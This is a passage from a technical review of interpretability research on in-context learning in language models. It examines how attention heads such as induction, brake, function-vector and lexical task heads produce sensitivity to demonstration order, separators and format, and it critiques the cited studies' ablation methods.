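UniBias did not compare its masks with masks of random heads. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows why this matters. It studies social bias, a different kind of bias, but selects heads in a similar way. Removing the heads that one such method identified as causing unfair answers reduced the rate of those answers no more than removing random heads from the same layers. The rate ranged from 64% to 100% across the random sets, so a comparison with only one random set could have been misleading. UniBias would be more convincing if masking eight random heads from the same layers left accuracy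 unchanged.

### Readers and brakes

Gao and Gao examined how opposing components combine in Qwen3-4B. The reader heads' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label token to the last, so a label at the end gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start. An individual reader head scores matching labels only 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher than other labels, so position can affect its attention more than class does.

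As an illustration, take a reader with a class preference of 0.3 nats and a positional preference that rises evenly to 0.7 nats over twelve label tokens. Six of the labels match the query. The ratio of its attention to the correct label over its attention to the wrong one depends on the order:

| Order of the demonstrations | Correct label : wrong label |
|---|---|
| Any order, with no positional preference | 1.35 |
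| Six wrong, then six correct | 1.98 |
| Five correct, six wrong, one correct | 1.07 |
| Six correct, then six wrong | 0.92 |

In the last row, this head takes more from the wrong label than from the correct one. If every head that reads from the labels did this and nothing counteracted them, the model would have a strong recency bias.

The opposition comes from the brake heads, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 that write against the most recently seen label. When Gao and Gao removed them, the margin rose by 1.39 nats and the model preferred whichever label came last. Removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised the margin by 0.22 nats.

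Removing the brakes increases the average margin by 1.39 nats, which means that they weaken the correct answer in general. If the last label is correct about half of the time, heads that suppressed only that label would help as often as they hurt, and removing them would leave the average margin roughly unchanged. Gao and Gao compare the brakes to copy-suppression heads, which earlier studies found to suppress a token that other heads are copying. The evidence that the brakes counteract recency comes from a separate measurement, not from the larger margin itself. Gao and Gao compared the margin for different positions of the last matching demonstration, with and without the brakes. The brakes seem to make the model less dependent on order, but also less confident.

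In Gao and Gao's experiment, shuffling shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The average margin on prompts of this length is only 0.68 nats, so a drop of one nat is enough to reverse a typical answer. The average margin stayed stable, but this is not evidence that order matters little. If the original orders were themselves random, a second random order should give the same average however sensitive the model is.

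The observed order sensitivity is therefore what remains after the readers and brakes partly cancel each other. The table suggests one reason they can't cancel completely. The second and third rows both end with a correct label, so a correction that depended only on the last label would be the same for both. But the reader's ratio is 1.98 in one and 1.07 in the other, because its positional preference applies to all twelve labels.

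The balance also changes with the number of demonstrations. With six, the brakes more than offset the readers' preference for recent labels, so the model is biased against those labels. With twelve, the brakes roughly cancel that preference on average. Gao and Gao also report this reversal in SmolLM3, where three heads account for most of the order effect. They do not explain the reversal, but it means that a test with six demonstrations could find the opposite bias from a test with more. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats, but Gao and Gao did not test whether those brakes also counteract recency bias.

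Heads counteract other influences besides recency. When the labels are meaningful words, some heads reduce the part of the margin that comes from the words' meanings. The effects of removing these heads one at a time add up to 1.7 nats in Qwen3-0.6B and 4.0 nats in Qwen3-8B. It is unclear what determines how strongly heads counteract these influences, since a short fine-tuning run on long prompts left the anti-recency heads as strong as before.

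Because of this cancellation, the net bias does not show how strong the opposing effects are. In a model with no average preference for recent labels, the heads that read the labels may have no positional preference, or they may have a strong one that other components fully offset. In the second case, a small change to either group could make the model favour early or late labels. This could partly explain why good orders transfer so poorly between models.

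Components that lower the last label's logit would also complicate the removal of biased heads. If Llama-2 7B has such components, UniBias would probably miss them, because its first criterion selects components that raise the logits of label words. Masking only the heads that favour the last label would then leave the suppressing components active, and the model could start to favour earlier labels. The search for balanced thresholds offers some protection, but only for prompts like the one used to set them.

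## Copying heads, repeated tokens and conflicting demonstrations

An attention head can raise a label's probability without a built-in bias toward that label, by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Language models have many such heads, called induction heads, and they work on any text. If "Mira Patel" appears early in a story, they make "Patel" more likely the next time "Mira" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard account of these heads and proposed that they produce most in-context learning. Some of the same researchers had first described them in 2021. Demonstrations repeat the same separators and labels many times, so this copying could make the answer depend on both order and format.

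### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B … A, an induction head predicts B. It depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one just before it. At B, it adds the information "the token before this was A" to the residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query vector that encodes A. Its key vector at B encodes the token before B, which the previous-token head wrote there. The two match, so the head attends to B.
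3. The head's value and output matrices copy B to the second A and raise the logit of B.

A model with one layer can't do this, because the key at B would contain no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues also found signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its positional encoding to the second A. The induction head then uses this to attend to the position after the first A.

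"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because the circuit could be traced only in small models without MLPs. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and raise that token's logit.

This procedure treats every earlier A alike. The previous-token head needs position to find the preceding token, but the match compares contents. A perfect induction head would therefore be sensitive to the order of tokens within a demonstration but not to the order of the demonstrations. Real heads depart from this when position also affects the match.

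### Repeated separators and competing successors

At the end of the foo/bar prompt, the current token is an arrow. Earlier arrows preceded bar, foo, bar and foo, so a head that matches only on the arrow attends equally to all four labels, whatever the query is. If the first foo demonstration has a colon instead of an arrow, the head matches two bars and one foo, so bar gets twice as much attention as foo, although the content of the prompt is the same. Literal copying can therefore produce format sensitivity, in addition to the majority-label bias of any head whose output doesn't depend on the query. This is a deduction from the mechanism. Changing one separator and patching the induction heads would test it directly.

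Some heads match on several recent tokens. If the query is "I would happily go again" and one demonstration is "I would never go again -> bar", both sentences end in "go again", so such a head would favour bar. Rewording the demonstration could change the answer even if its meaning stayed the same.

If A has appeared twice, first before B and later before C, a copying head can attend to both B and C when A appears again. If the head scores C 0.5 nats higher, C gets 62% of the attention they share and B gets 38%. Suppose full attention to a token adds 4 nats to that token's logit. C then gains 2.5 nats and B gains 1.5, which makes C about 2.7 times as probable as B if their logits are otherwise equal. Even a mild preference for later positions can therefore affect the prediction when the same separator has preceded different labels.

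Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this situation with random tokens. One token recurred several times, each time with a different successor, and appeared again at the end of the prompt. They averaged the results over 5,000 prompts to cancel out biases toward particular tokens. In four transformers and three recurrent or state-space models, probability peaked at each successor, and the height of the peak depended on the successor's position. Mistral assigned higher probability to later successors, and Falcon-Mamba to earlier ones. In Gemma, the most probable successors were in the middle when there were few repetitions and at the end when there were many.

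They also put a different token before each occurrence of A, so that the prompt contained sequences such as X A M and B A H, and ended the prompt with X A. The transformers mostly gave M the highest probability, but tokens that followed A in the other sequences, such as H, still had smaller peaks. In a prompt with demonstrations, the separator corresponds to A and the end of the sentence corresponds to X. The sentence can help the model choose the right label, but some of the other labels still get some probability because they follow the same separator.

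### Recall from a shuffled list

In the original free-recall test, people repeat a word list in any order. They remember its beginning and end best. They also tend to follow one recalled word with a neighbour from the list, a pattern psychologists call contiguity, and that neighbour is more often the word after it than the word before.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, adapted the test for language models. They put 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability the model assigned to every other list word as the next token. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out links in meaning between particular words. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

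In five of the eight models, the probability peaked at the word that had followed the repeated one. In base Mistral it peaked at the repeated word itself, and in both versions of Llama it was nearly flat. The word before the repeated one had no comparable peak, so the models show contiguity only forward and only over a single step. Llama, Mistral and Gemma also showed a slight recency effect, giving somewhat higher probability to words near the end of the list.

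The researchers then removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, or 100 random heads from outside the top 300. These are the probabilities of the following word in the base models:

| Base model | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
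| Gemma 2 9B | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Removing the induction heads lowered the probability in every model, though hardly at all in Llama. Removing random heads usually raised it, perhaps because some of those heads normally suppress copying. An important exception is base Gemma, which had by far the strongest peak of the four. In that model, removing random heads destroyed nearly as much of the peak as removing induction heads did. The instruction-tuned models give clearer support for the role of induction heads. In Mistral, the probability was 4.3% with only the top induction head removed, 1.4% with 100 induction heads removed and 6.9% with 100 random heads removed.

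Ranking heads by induction score may not separate induction heads from the rest very well, because most heads in each model scored about the same. In instruction-tuned Llama, the scores averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

In a second experiment, the prompt alternated lists of 14 letters with exact copies of them, and the model had to copy the last list. Only Llama and Qwen learned this reliably. Instruction-tuned Llama moved to the correct next letter 98% of the time when intact, 28% with 50 induction heads removed and 90% with 50 random heads removed. The difference mostly disappeared when 100 heads were removed, with accuracy at 12% for induction heads and 21% for random heads. Instruction-tuned Qwen fell to zero with 100 random heads removed. Removing so many heads probably damages the model too much for the comparison to be informative.

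These experiments are good evidence that induction heads support copying in order. They don't show that these heads cause recency, because removing either kind of head often strengthened it. The list contained only one earlier occurrence of the repeated word, so the experiments couldn't test whether a head attends more to an early or a late match. *Beyond Semantics* is more relevant to that question.

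### Copying labels, true or false

In a classification prompt, the same label can follow different sentences, so a useful copying head has to match on more than exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues found a head that did this in a 13-billion-parameter model. They gave it lines such as "July lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colons, the head put about 65% of its attention on numbers from lines in the right category. It also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction head. Gao and Gao's reader heads, which match sentences by class, work in a similar way.

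Exact copying and copying by meaning seem to use partly separate heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words as units. Without the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Copying nonsense tokens also depended on these heads. Prompts with arbitrary labels such as foo and bar may therefore depend more on literal copying than prompts with meaningful labels do.

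Copying by class becomes harmful when the labels are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models demonstrations in which every class had another class's label, and used the logit lens to read off an answer after each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy with true and false labels was similar until about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with true labels and fell with false ones. With false labels, the full model averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets. Removing the attention heads after layer 16 raised this to 47.6%, while removing the MLPs after layer 16 raised it only to 38.0%.

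To find the heads responsible, they gave high scores to heads that attended to labels whose inputs had the same class as the query, and low scores to heads that attended to the other labels. They chose the top five heads in GPT-J on a toy task and removed them on the 14 real datasets. This shrank the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average and hardly changed accuracy with true demonstrations. Removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, while random sets of heads produced an average difference of about zero.

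Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads", but the way they selected the heads doesn't show that the heads distinguish false labels from true ones. A head that copies the labels of similar examples would copy both kinds. When the labels are true, the model can do without these heads because it can often get the answer from its weights.

When half the labels were false, which is closer to the usual problem of conflicting demonstrations, removing the five heads narrowed the gap by only 15.1%, while removing random heads widened it by 16.5%. The GPT-J figures also do not generalize across models. In GPT-NeoX, removing all the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with false labels.

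Later work placed these heads in a larger circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition with answers that are off by one. The models split the task into two steps, ordinary addition and a shift inferred from the demonstrations. The study identified previous-token heads and a further group, consolidation heads, that also take part in handling false demonstrations.

Other heads suppress copying, seemingly whether or not the copied statement is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated earlier experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B using prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then asked for the fact. Strengthening certain heads produced more true answers. But when the prompt stated the correct fact, the same heads suppressed the correct answer too. Like the brake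 heads in Qwen3-4B, they reduce copying in general, which helps only when the copied token is wrong.

### One wrong demonstration among correct ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested how much a single wrong demonstration affects a model. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the other, invented words stand for colours and objects. The models could do neither task reliably without demonstrations. The researchers then changed one demonstration so it followed a different rule.

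Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and both tasks, accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and by up to 58 points in the arithmetic task. It still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operators would follow the corrupted one half the time, so the corrupted example did influence the answers, but the raw percentages overstate its effect.

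Jiao and colleagues used logit attribution to find the heads involved, measuring how much each head's output raises the logit for the correct rule relative to the corrupted one. They called a head susceptible if this difference fell sharply when one demonstration was wrong. Most susceptible heads were in late layers. They also looked for "vulnerability heads", which attend heavily to one demonstration and change their output a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. These were mostly in early and middle layers.

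The next table gives the relative change in accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts when they masked some of these heads:

| Model | 5 susceptible | 8 susceptible | 5 vulnerability | 8 vulnerability | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +10.33% | +8.41% | +1.58% | +4.91% | −2.34% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.58% | +1.94% | +1.94% | +0.88% | −2.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.93% | +4.34% | −0.03% | +11.12% | −2.15% |
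| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.30% | +2.00% | +3.89% | +4.63% | −2.56% |

The 10.33% gain is relative and comes from the smallest model. From a starting accuracy of 60%, it would be about six points. With five susceptible heads masked, the other three models gained less than 2%, which is close to the margin of error. The heads contribute to the failure, but most of the influence of a wrong demonstration must reach the answer in other ways.

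The position of the wrong demonstration also mattered, even though all the demonstrations were equally informative. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12 to 23%. This links the effect of a conflict to the order of the prompt, but the evidence is weak. With four demonstrations, the arithmetic results for each position come from 60 queries with three trials each, so chance would produce some variation. There is also no comparison with masking random heads for the reduction in variance.

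The arithmetic task is also a poor example of literal copying. A prompt may contain "7 ? 2 = 5" and ask for "6 ? 3". If the model wrongly subtracts, it answers 3, but copying the corrupted answer would give 5. The model must have taken the rule from the demonstration and applied it to new numbers. In the task with invented words, copying could produce the error directly, because the same invented word appears with two different colours.

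### Heads that carry the task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) present the main challenge to copying as an explanation in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact description of the task. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In most of their models, inserting the sum of the top heads' average outputs restored much of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

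Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads, but induction and function-vector heads overlap in some models, and function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious harm when the top induction heads were left in place.

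This contradicts an earlier conclusion. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the 1% or 3% of heads that best matched repeated tokens and concluded that these heads were essential for learning from demonstrations, but they did not exempt heads that also carry task information. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

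The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on answers in tasks with demonstrations, but chose induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. They selected and tested the heads on separate tasks, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that copying helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

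### How much of the fragility copying can explain

If literal induction heads contribute so little to accuracy in larger models, those models probably don't solve tasks from demonstrations mainly by copying. That is expected for a task such as naming capitals, where the prompt usually contains no answer to copy. The heads that copy labels in the foo/bar prompt match on class, so Yin and Steinhardt's induction score, which uses random tokens, could miss some of them.

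A head can also contribute to fragility without affecting average accuracy. For example, if an induction head always favoured the label after the most recent arrow, removing it might make the answer less dependent on order but leave average accuracy unchanged. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy, not its variation across orders. Repeating their ablations on shuffled demonstrations and on prompts with mixed separators would show whether induction heads contribute to the instability.

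Function-vector heads may be sensitive to order too. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that in GPT-J the heads with the largest effects attend most strongly to the label tokens, although only three of them also scored high on matching repeated random tokens. If position affects that attention, reordering the demonstrations could change how these heads represent the task. Detecting this would require comparing the heads' output across the possible orders of a single prompt's demonstrations, because the standard function vector averages over many prompts.

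## How the format of a prompt activates the representation of a task

An instruction and a list of demonstrations can specify the same task, but accuracy often differs between the two. One explanation is that both prompts activate the same internal representation of the task, but to different degrees. If the activation is weak, other associations in the prompt can determine the answer instead.

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 17 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming the company behind a product. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

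### Lexical task heads

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for attention heads whose output decodes to a description of the task rather than to the answer. For each task, they listed words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head counts as a lexical task head for a given prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded tokens is on the list. It counts as one for a style of prompting if it passes this test on at least 10% of the prompts.

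This threshold is low, since a head can meet it while failing on nine out of ten prompts. The word lists also depend on judgement, although comparable heads were identified using lists written by three other language models.

Heads were selected separately for prompts with instructions and prompts with demonstrations, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's heads. Similar tasks also shared many heads, but the same head can produce different outputs for different tasks. The layer-16 head that decodes to "cities" in prompts about capitals decodes to "companies" in prompts about products.

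Patching the heads' average output into bare queries such as "Japan:" gives better evidence that the two styles share a representation. It raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the average came from instructions or from demonstrations. An average from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Patching these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task.

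Lexical task heads are mostly distinct from the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied, and function vectors seem to depend more on format. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal. Changing the format could therefore change one representation of the task while leaving another largely intact.

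### Weak activation and its repair

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy also rose with the number or output strength of these heads as the researchers added demonstrations. But extra demonstrations could improve accuracy in other ways, so these correlations don't show that stronger activation caused the improvement.

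To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues took prompts the model had answered wrongly and replaced the output of the lexical task heads with their average output on successful prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor. This corrected some of the answers. As the factor increased, more of the heads that decode to the answer itself, which they call retrieval heads, decoded to the correct answer, and these heads added more to that answer's logit. The lexical task heads therefore seem to influence which fact the model retrieves, without supplying the fact themselves.

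Yang and colleagues say only that this repairs "a portion" of failed prompts. For three tasks with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, they report that activating the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of the performance, which leaves at least half unexplained.

Scaling up the output of the lexical task heads would correct some failures but not all. Suppose a wrong answer starts 2 nats ahead of the right one, and the lexical task heads add 1.5 nats to the right one through the retrieval heads. The wrong answer still leads by 0.5 nats. If doubling the lexical task heads' output doubled their effect, the right answer would lead by 1 nat. But no scaling factor will help if the model hasn't learned the fact or the retrieval heads don't respond to the signal.

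Scaling up the output of heads too much also damages the model's responses. In a test on 164 programming problems, moderately increasing the output of the heads for "Python" switched the model from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. A larger increase made it repeat the word "Python".

The repairs show that a strong task signal can correct an answer, but not that a weak signal caused the original error. The patch adds information from successful prompts, which could compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model. A stronger test would reduce these heads' output in successful prompts to the level found in failed ones. If the model then made the same errors, weak activation would be a much more convincing explanation.

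### Competing tasks

A prompt can also activate the wrong task. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, so the correct answer is Dodge, which made the car used as the Bluesmobile in the film *The Blues Brothers*. But North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, and the model answers "America".

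Prompts with a demonstration that could be read as naming either a producer or a country activated fewer lexical task heads for naming a producer than prompts with clear demonstrations, such as "Gmail: Google", and activated them less strongly. Heads for naming a country became more active. The model therefore seems to represent both tasks at once, and the unintended one can determine the answer.

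In a second example, the model saw the demonstrations [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, then chose the even number from a new list 94% of the time. When the researchers reversed the second list to [4, 3], accuracy fell to 0%. The reversed demonstrations fit two rules equally well, "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". The drop therefore shows that the model completely preferred one rule over the other, rather than that it failed to learn from the demonstrations. The heads identified for the even-number rule also decode to words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which could just describe a list of two numbers.

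Both experiments changed the content of the demonstrations, not their format. They could still help explain order sensitivity, because an ambiguous demonstration might activate the competing task more strongly in some positions. Placing Hwasong-6 at different positions in a longer list while measuring both groups of heads would test this.

### Changing one character between demonstrations

Yang and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and the number and choice of demonstrations, but not the separators. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the demonstrations the same and changed only the character between them, trying the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols.

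On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. On ARC-Challenge, the gaps were only 5.8, 1.8 and 10.5 points. A larger model was not consistently less sensitive to the separator. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B had a slightly smaller gap on MMLU (16.1 points) but a larger one on CommonsenseQA (40.0 points, up from 29.1).

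Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of 30 results, so one bad separator can make it large. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79% and 82% with every separator except the question mark, which lowered accuracy to 65%. GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, 45.6 points, but it would have been 17.6 points without the question mark and the colon. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o on its written answers and had to write a new answer extractor because the standard one failed. Some of GPT-4o's lowest scores could reflect answers that the extractor misread.

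The separator also mattered in classification with arbitrary labels such as "class_00", which are similar to "foo" and "bar". On Banking77, a dataset of customer requests to a bank, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the demonstrations.

Su and colleagues report that fine-tuning with randomly varied separators did not help, but their tables suggest there was little sensitivity left to correct. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across the 30 separators, compared with 2.2 after fine-tuning with random ones. They give no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or the model had little to begin with.

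### Marking where a demonstration ends

A separator could affect the answer by showing where one demonstration ends and the next begins. If spaces replace the line breaks in the foo/bar prompt, "bar We laughed the whole evening" runs together, and the model has to infer that "bar" belongs to the sentence before it.

Su and colleagues tested a remedy that bears on this explanation. They added an introductory line that named the separator, then repeated the tests with all 30 characters. The gaps in the table are calculated from their results for individual separators:

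| Model and test | Average accuracy, not named | Average accuracy, named | Gap, not named | Gap, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7% | 63.9% | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |

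Average accuracy rose in every row, and Su and colleagues conclude that naming the separator makes models more robust. But the gap barely changed in two rows and grew considerably in another. If unclear boundaries were the main problem, naming the separator should have narrowed the gap.

The largest gains in accuracy, more than 25 points for the two Llama models on CommonsenseQA, could come partly from a description of the task. The researchers added a whole introductory line to those prompts, which named the separator but also told the model that it was reading multiple-choice questions with answers. The MMLU prompts already had an introductory line, so they only had to name the separator in it. The MMLU results therefore better isolate the effect of naming the separator, and only Qwen improved substantially on MMLU.

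These experiments show that information about the separator can change the answer. They don't show whether that information makes the model represent boundaries more clearly, because they didn't examine or alter an internal boundary signal.

### Holding information about the task

Template tokens, such as separators, could also collect information about the demonstrations and make it available to the query. When Bai and colleagues let each model process the whole prompt but hid the template from the query, average accuracy fell by 32.8 points in Llama 2 7B, 33.5 in Llama 2 13B and 22.8 in Mistral 7B. Hiding the content words instead lowered accuracy by less than 4 points in each model.

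Bai and colleagues then deleted the content words from the prompt, so that no other token could take in information from them. In four models from the first Llama generation and its open reproduction, accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower than when the words were only hidden. Other tokens must therefore have taken in useful information from the content words when they were hidden. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the template tokens and stopwords (including punctuation), but the label tokens could have taken it in too, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

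The division between template tokens and stopwords is also uncertain because the newline belongs to both groups. In OpenLlama 3B, accuracy on each of the six datasets was exactly the same whether the query had access to both the stopwords and the content words or to the content words alone. Yet access to the stopwords without the content words raised accuracy by 33.7 points over a prompt with no demonstrations. The exact match may mean that two of the settings hid the same tokens.

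A further experiment supports the simpler view that the template mainly signals that a label comes next. When Bai and colleagues deleted the template from the demonstrations and the query, leaving only basic separators, accuracy fell to 0% in every model. Restoring the template's last token at the end of the prompt returned accuracy to its original level, so the drop came mainly from losing that signal rather than from losing stored information.

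They also replaced the template's words without removing its structure. These are average accuracies over the six classification tasks, with four demonstrations:

| Template | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| Input and label markers exchanged | 57.8% | 49.8% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Same random strings in every demonstration | 52.6% | 15.5% | 49.3% | 68.2% |
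| New random strings in every demonstration | 38.8% | 11.6% | 24.3% | 64.2% |

Both meaning and repetition matter, but how much each matters varies widely between models. Reusing the same random strings, rather than using new ones each time, doubled Llama 13B's accuracy. Induction heads could explain part of this benefit, but Bai and colleagues did not look at individual heads.

These interventions provide causal evidence that the query uses template positions, but not that those positions store the task.

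### Steering attention towards the relevant label

The separator could also affect which label the model uses. If it makes the layout clearer, an attention head at the end of the prompt might find the matching demonstration more easily.

Su and colleagues looked for this effect in a dictionary task, where the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model has to give the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The score for the correct key, relative to the other keys, was 25% higher with a newline than with a space, a statistically significant difference.

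These scores are called attention scores, but they were computed by feature ablation, which removes or replaces parts of the input and measures the change in output. They therefore measure how much the output depends on the correct key, not how much any head attends to it. A model that finds the right value more often would almost have to depend more on the right key, so the higher score may largely be another measure of the higher accuracy.

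A direct test would be to transfer the attention weights from a prompt with newlines to the same prompt with spaces. If accuracy rose, attention would be part of the causal path. However, the two prompts might not line up token for token. Tokenisers often join a space to the word after it, so changing the separator can also change the first token of the next demonstration.

### Different changes, different failures

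The evidence for lexical task heads may not apply to separators. Rewording an instruction changes how explicitly the prompt states the task. Replacing a template removes cues about the role of each part, while changing a punctuation mark may affect only the boundary between demonstrations. All three changes could weaken the same task representation, or they could disrupt separate mechanisms.

The errors seem to differ in kind. With random strings as its template, Llama 7B scored 11.4% on SST-2, so far below chance that it must usually have produced something other than a valid label. In Yang and colleagues' Bluesmobile example, the model gives a sensible answer to the wrong question. Su and colleagues scored the open models on the log-probabilities of the answer options, so those models could not lose points by failing to produce an option. The separator must have caused their errors on MMLU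 by changing how they ranked the options.

Measuring the output of lexical task heads with each of the 30 separators would show whether these failures have a common cause. If the output fell along with accuracy, and restoring it recovered the correct answers, weak task activation could also explain why changing a single character lowers accuracy. If accuracy fell while the output stayed the same, the separator would have to act through another part of the model.

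## What pretraining text teaches about order and format

A transformer's architecture does not distinguish a colon from an arrow. Every token has a random embedding before training, so if the two symbols were swapped throughout the training text, they would also swap roles in the trained model. A preference for one separator that many models share must therefore come from their training text, or from the way the tokeniser splits it. Order is different because the causal mask and positional encodings distinguish positions before training begins, though training can still strengthen or weaken their effect.

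According to one proposal, both kinds of sensitivity come from pretraining text. Models handle formats well if those formats were common in training, and they favour recent tokens because in ordinary text these best predict the next one. Words tend to cluster, so a name from the last paragraph is more likely to recur than one from several pages back. *Lost in the Middle* cites earlier studies that found this pattern in news articles, emails and social media posts. But when the demonstrations in a prompt are in random order, the last label is no more informative than the first, so favouring recent tokens causes errors.

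### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Researchers seldom know how often a model has met a format, so they use perplexity as a substitute. For a prompt of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that prompts with lower perplexity work better. They tested three sizes of OPT and the 176-billion-parameter Bloom. For each task they wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand, then expanded these to between 94 and 178 by paraphrasing with GPT-3 and translating into other languages and back. They computed each prompt's perplexity with the input but without the label, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. The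 prompts contained no demonstrations, so the results concern wording.

On AG News, OPT-175B scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across tasks, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy varied widely. The hypothesis predicts negative values:

| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics | −0.77 | −0.44 |
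| DBpedia, article topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop, news topics | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| CoLA, grammaticality | −0.04 | −0.25 |
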